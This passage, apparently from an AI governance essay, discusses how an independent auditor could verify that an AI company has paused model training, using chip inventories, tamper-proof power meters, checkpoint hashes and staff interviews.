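- what the company had promised not to do, including whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counted;
- whether the promise covered rented chips, foreign subsidiaries and partners that might train a model for it;
- how far any unfinished run had got, since the company could resume from its last checkpoint;
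- how much warning others would get before training resumed.

A foreign government would need more than this, because if one American company stopped, the other companies and the American government could continue. China would learn little about the United States as a whole from even a perfect audit of that company.

In some ways a company is easier to check than a state. It buys most of its chips from a few suppliers, its employees can leave and talk, and its government can punish it for lying. But it would give up revenue and reveal information while its competitors gave up nothing. An independent auditor could limit what the company reveals by inspecting its records and publishing only whether it had kept its promise. Coe and Vaynman recommend this kind of third party for states, if both sides trust it. Rivals might not trust an auditor the company had chosen and paid.

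Occasional visits wouldn't be enough, because at the speed assumed above, 100,000 chips could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations between two quarterly audits. The auditor would need continuous records from meters the company couldn't alter, along with a list of all the company's chips, its cloud bills and hashes of its latest checkpoints. It would also need to interview staff in private. The company could make this much easier by switching off the clusters it used for training and letting the auditor seal their power supplies, as long as it had enough other chips to serve its customers.

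Auditors who check a company's safety procedures can find out whether it follows its own rules, but they have no halt to verify if it has not promised to stop training. They could still make a later pause easier to check by insisting that the company keep complete records of its chips and what it runs on them.
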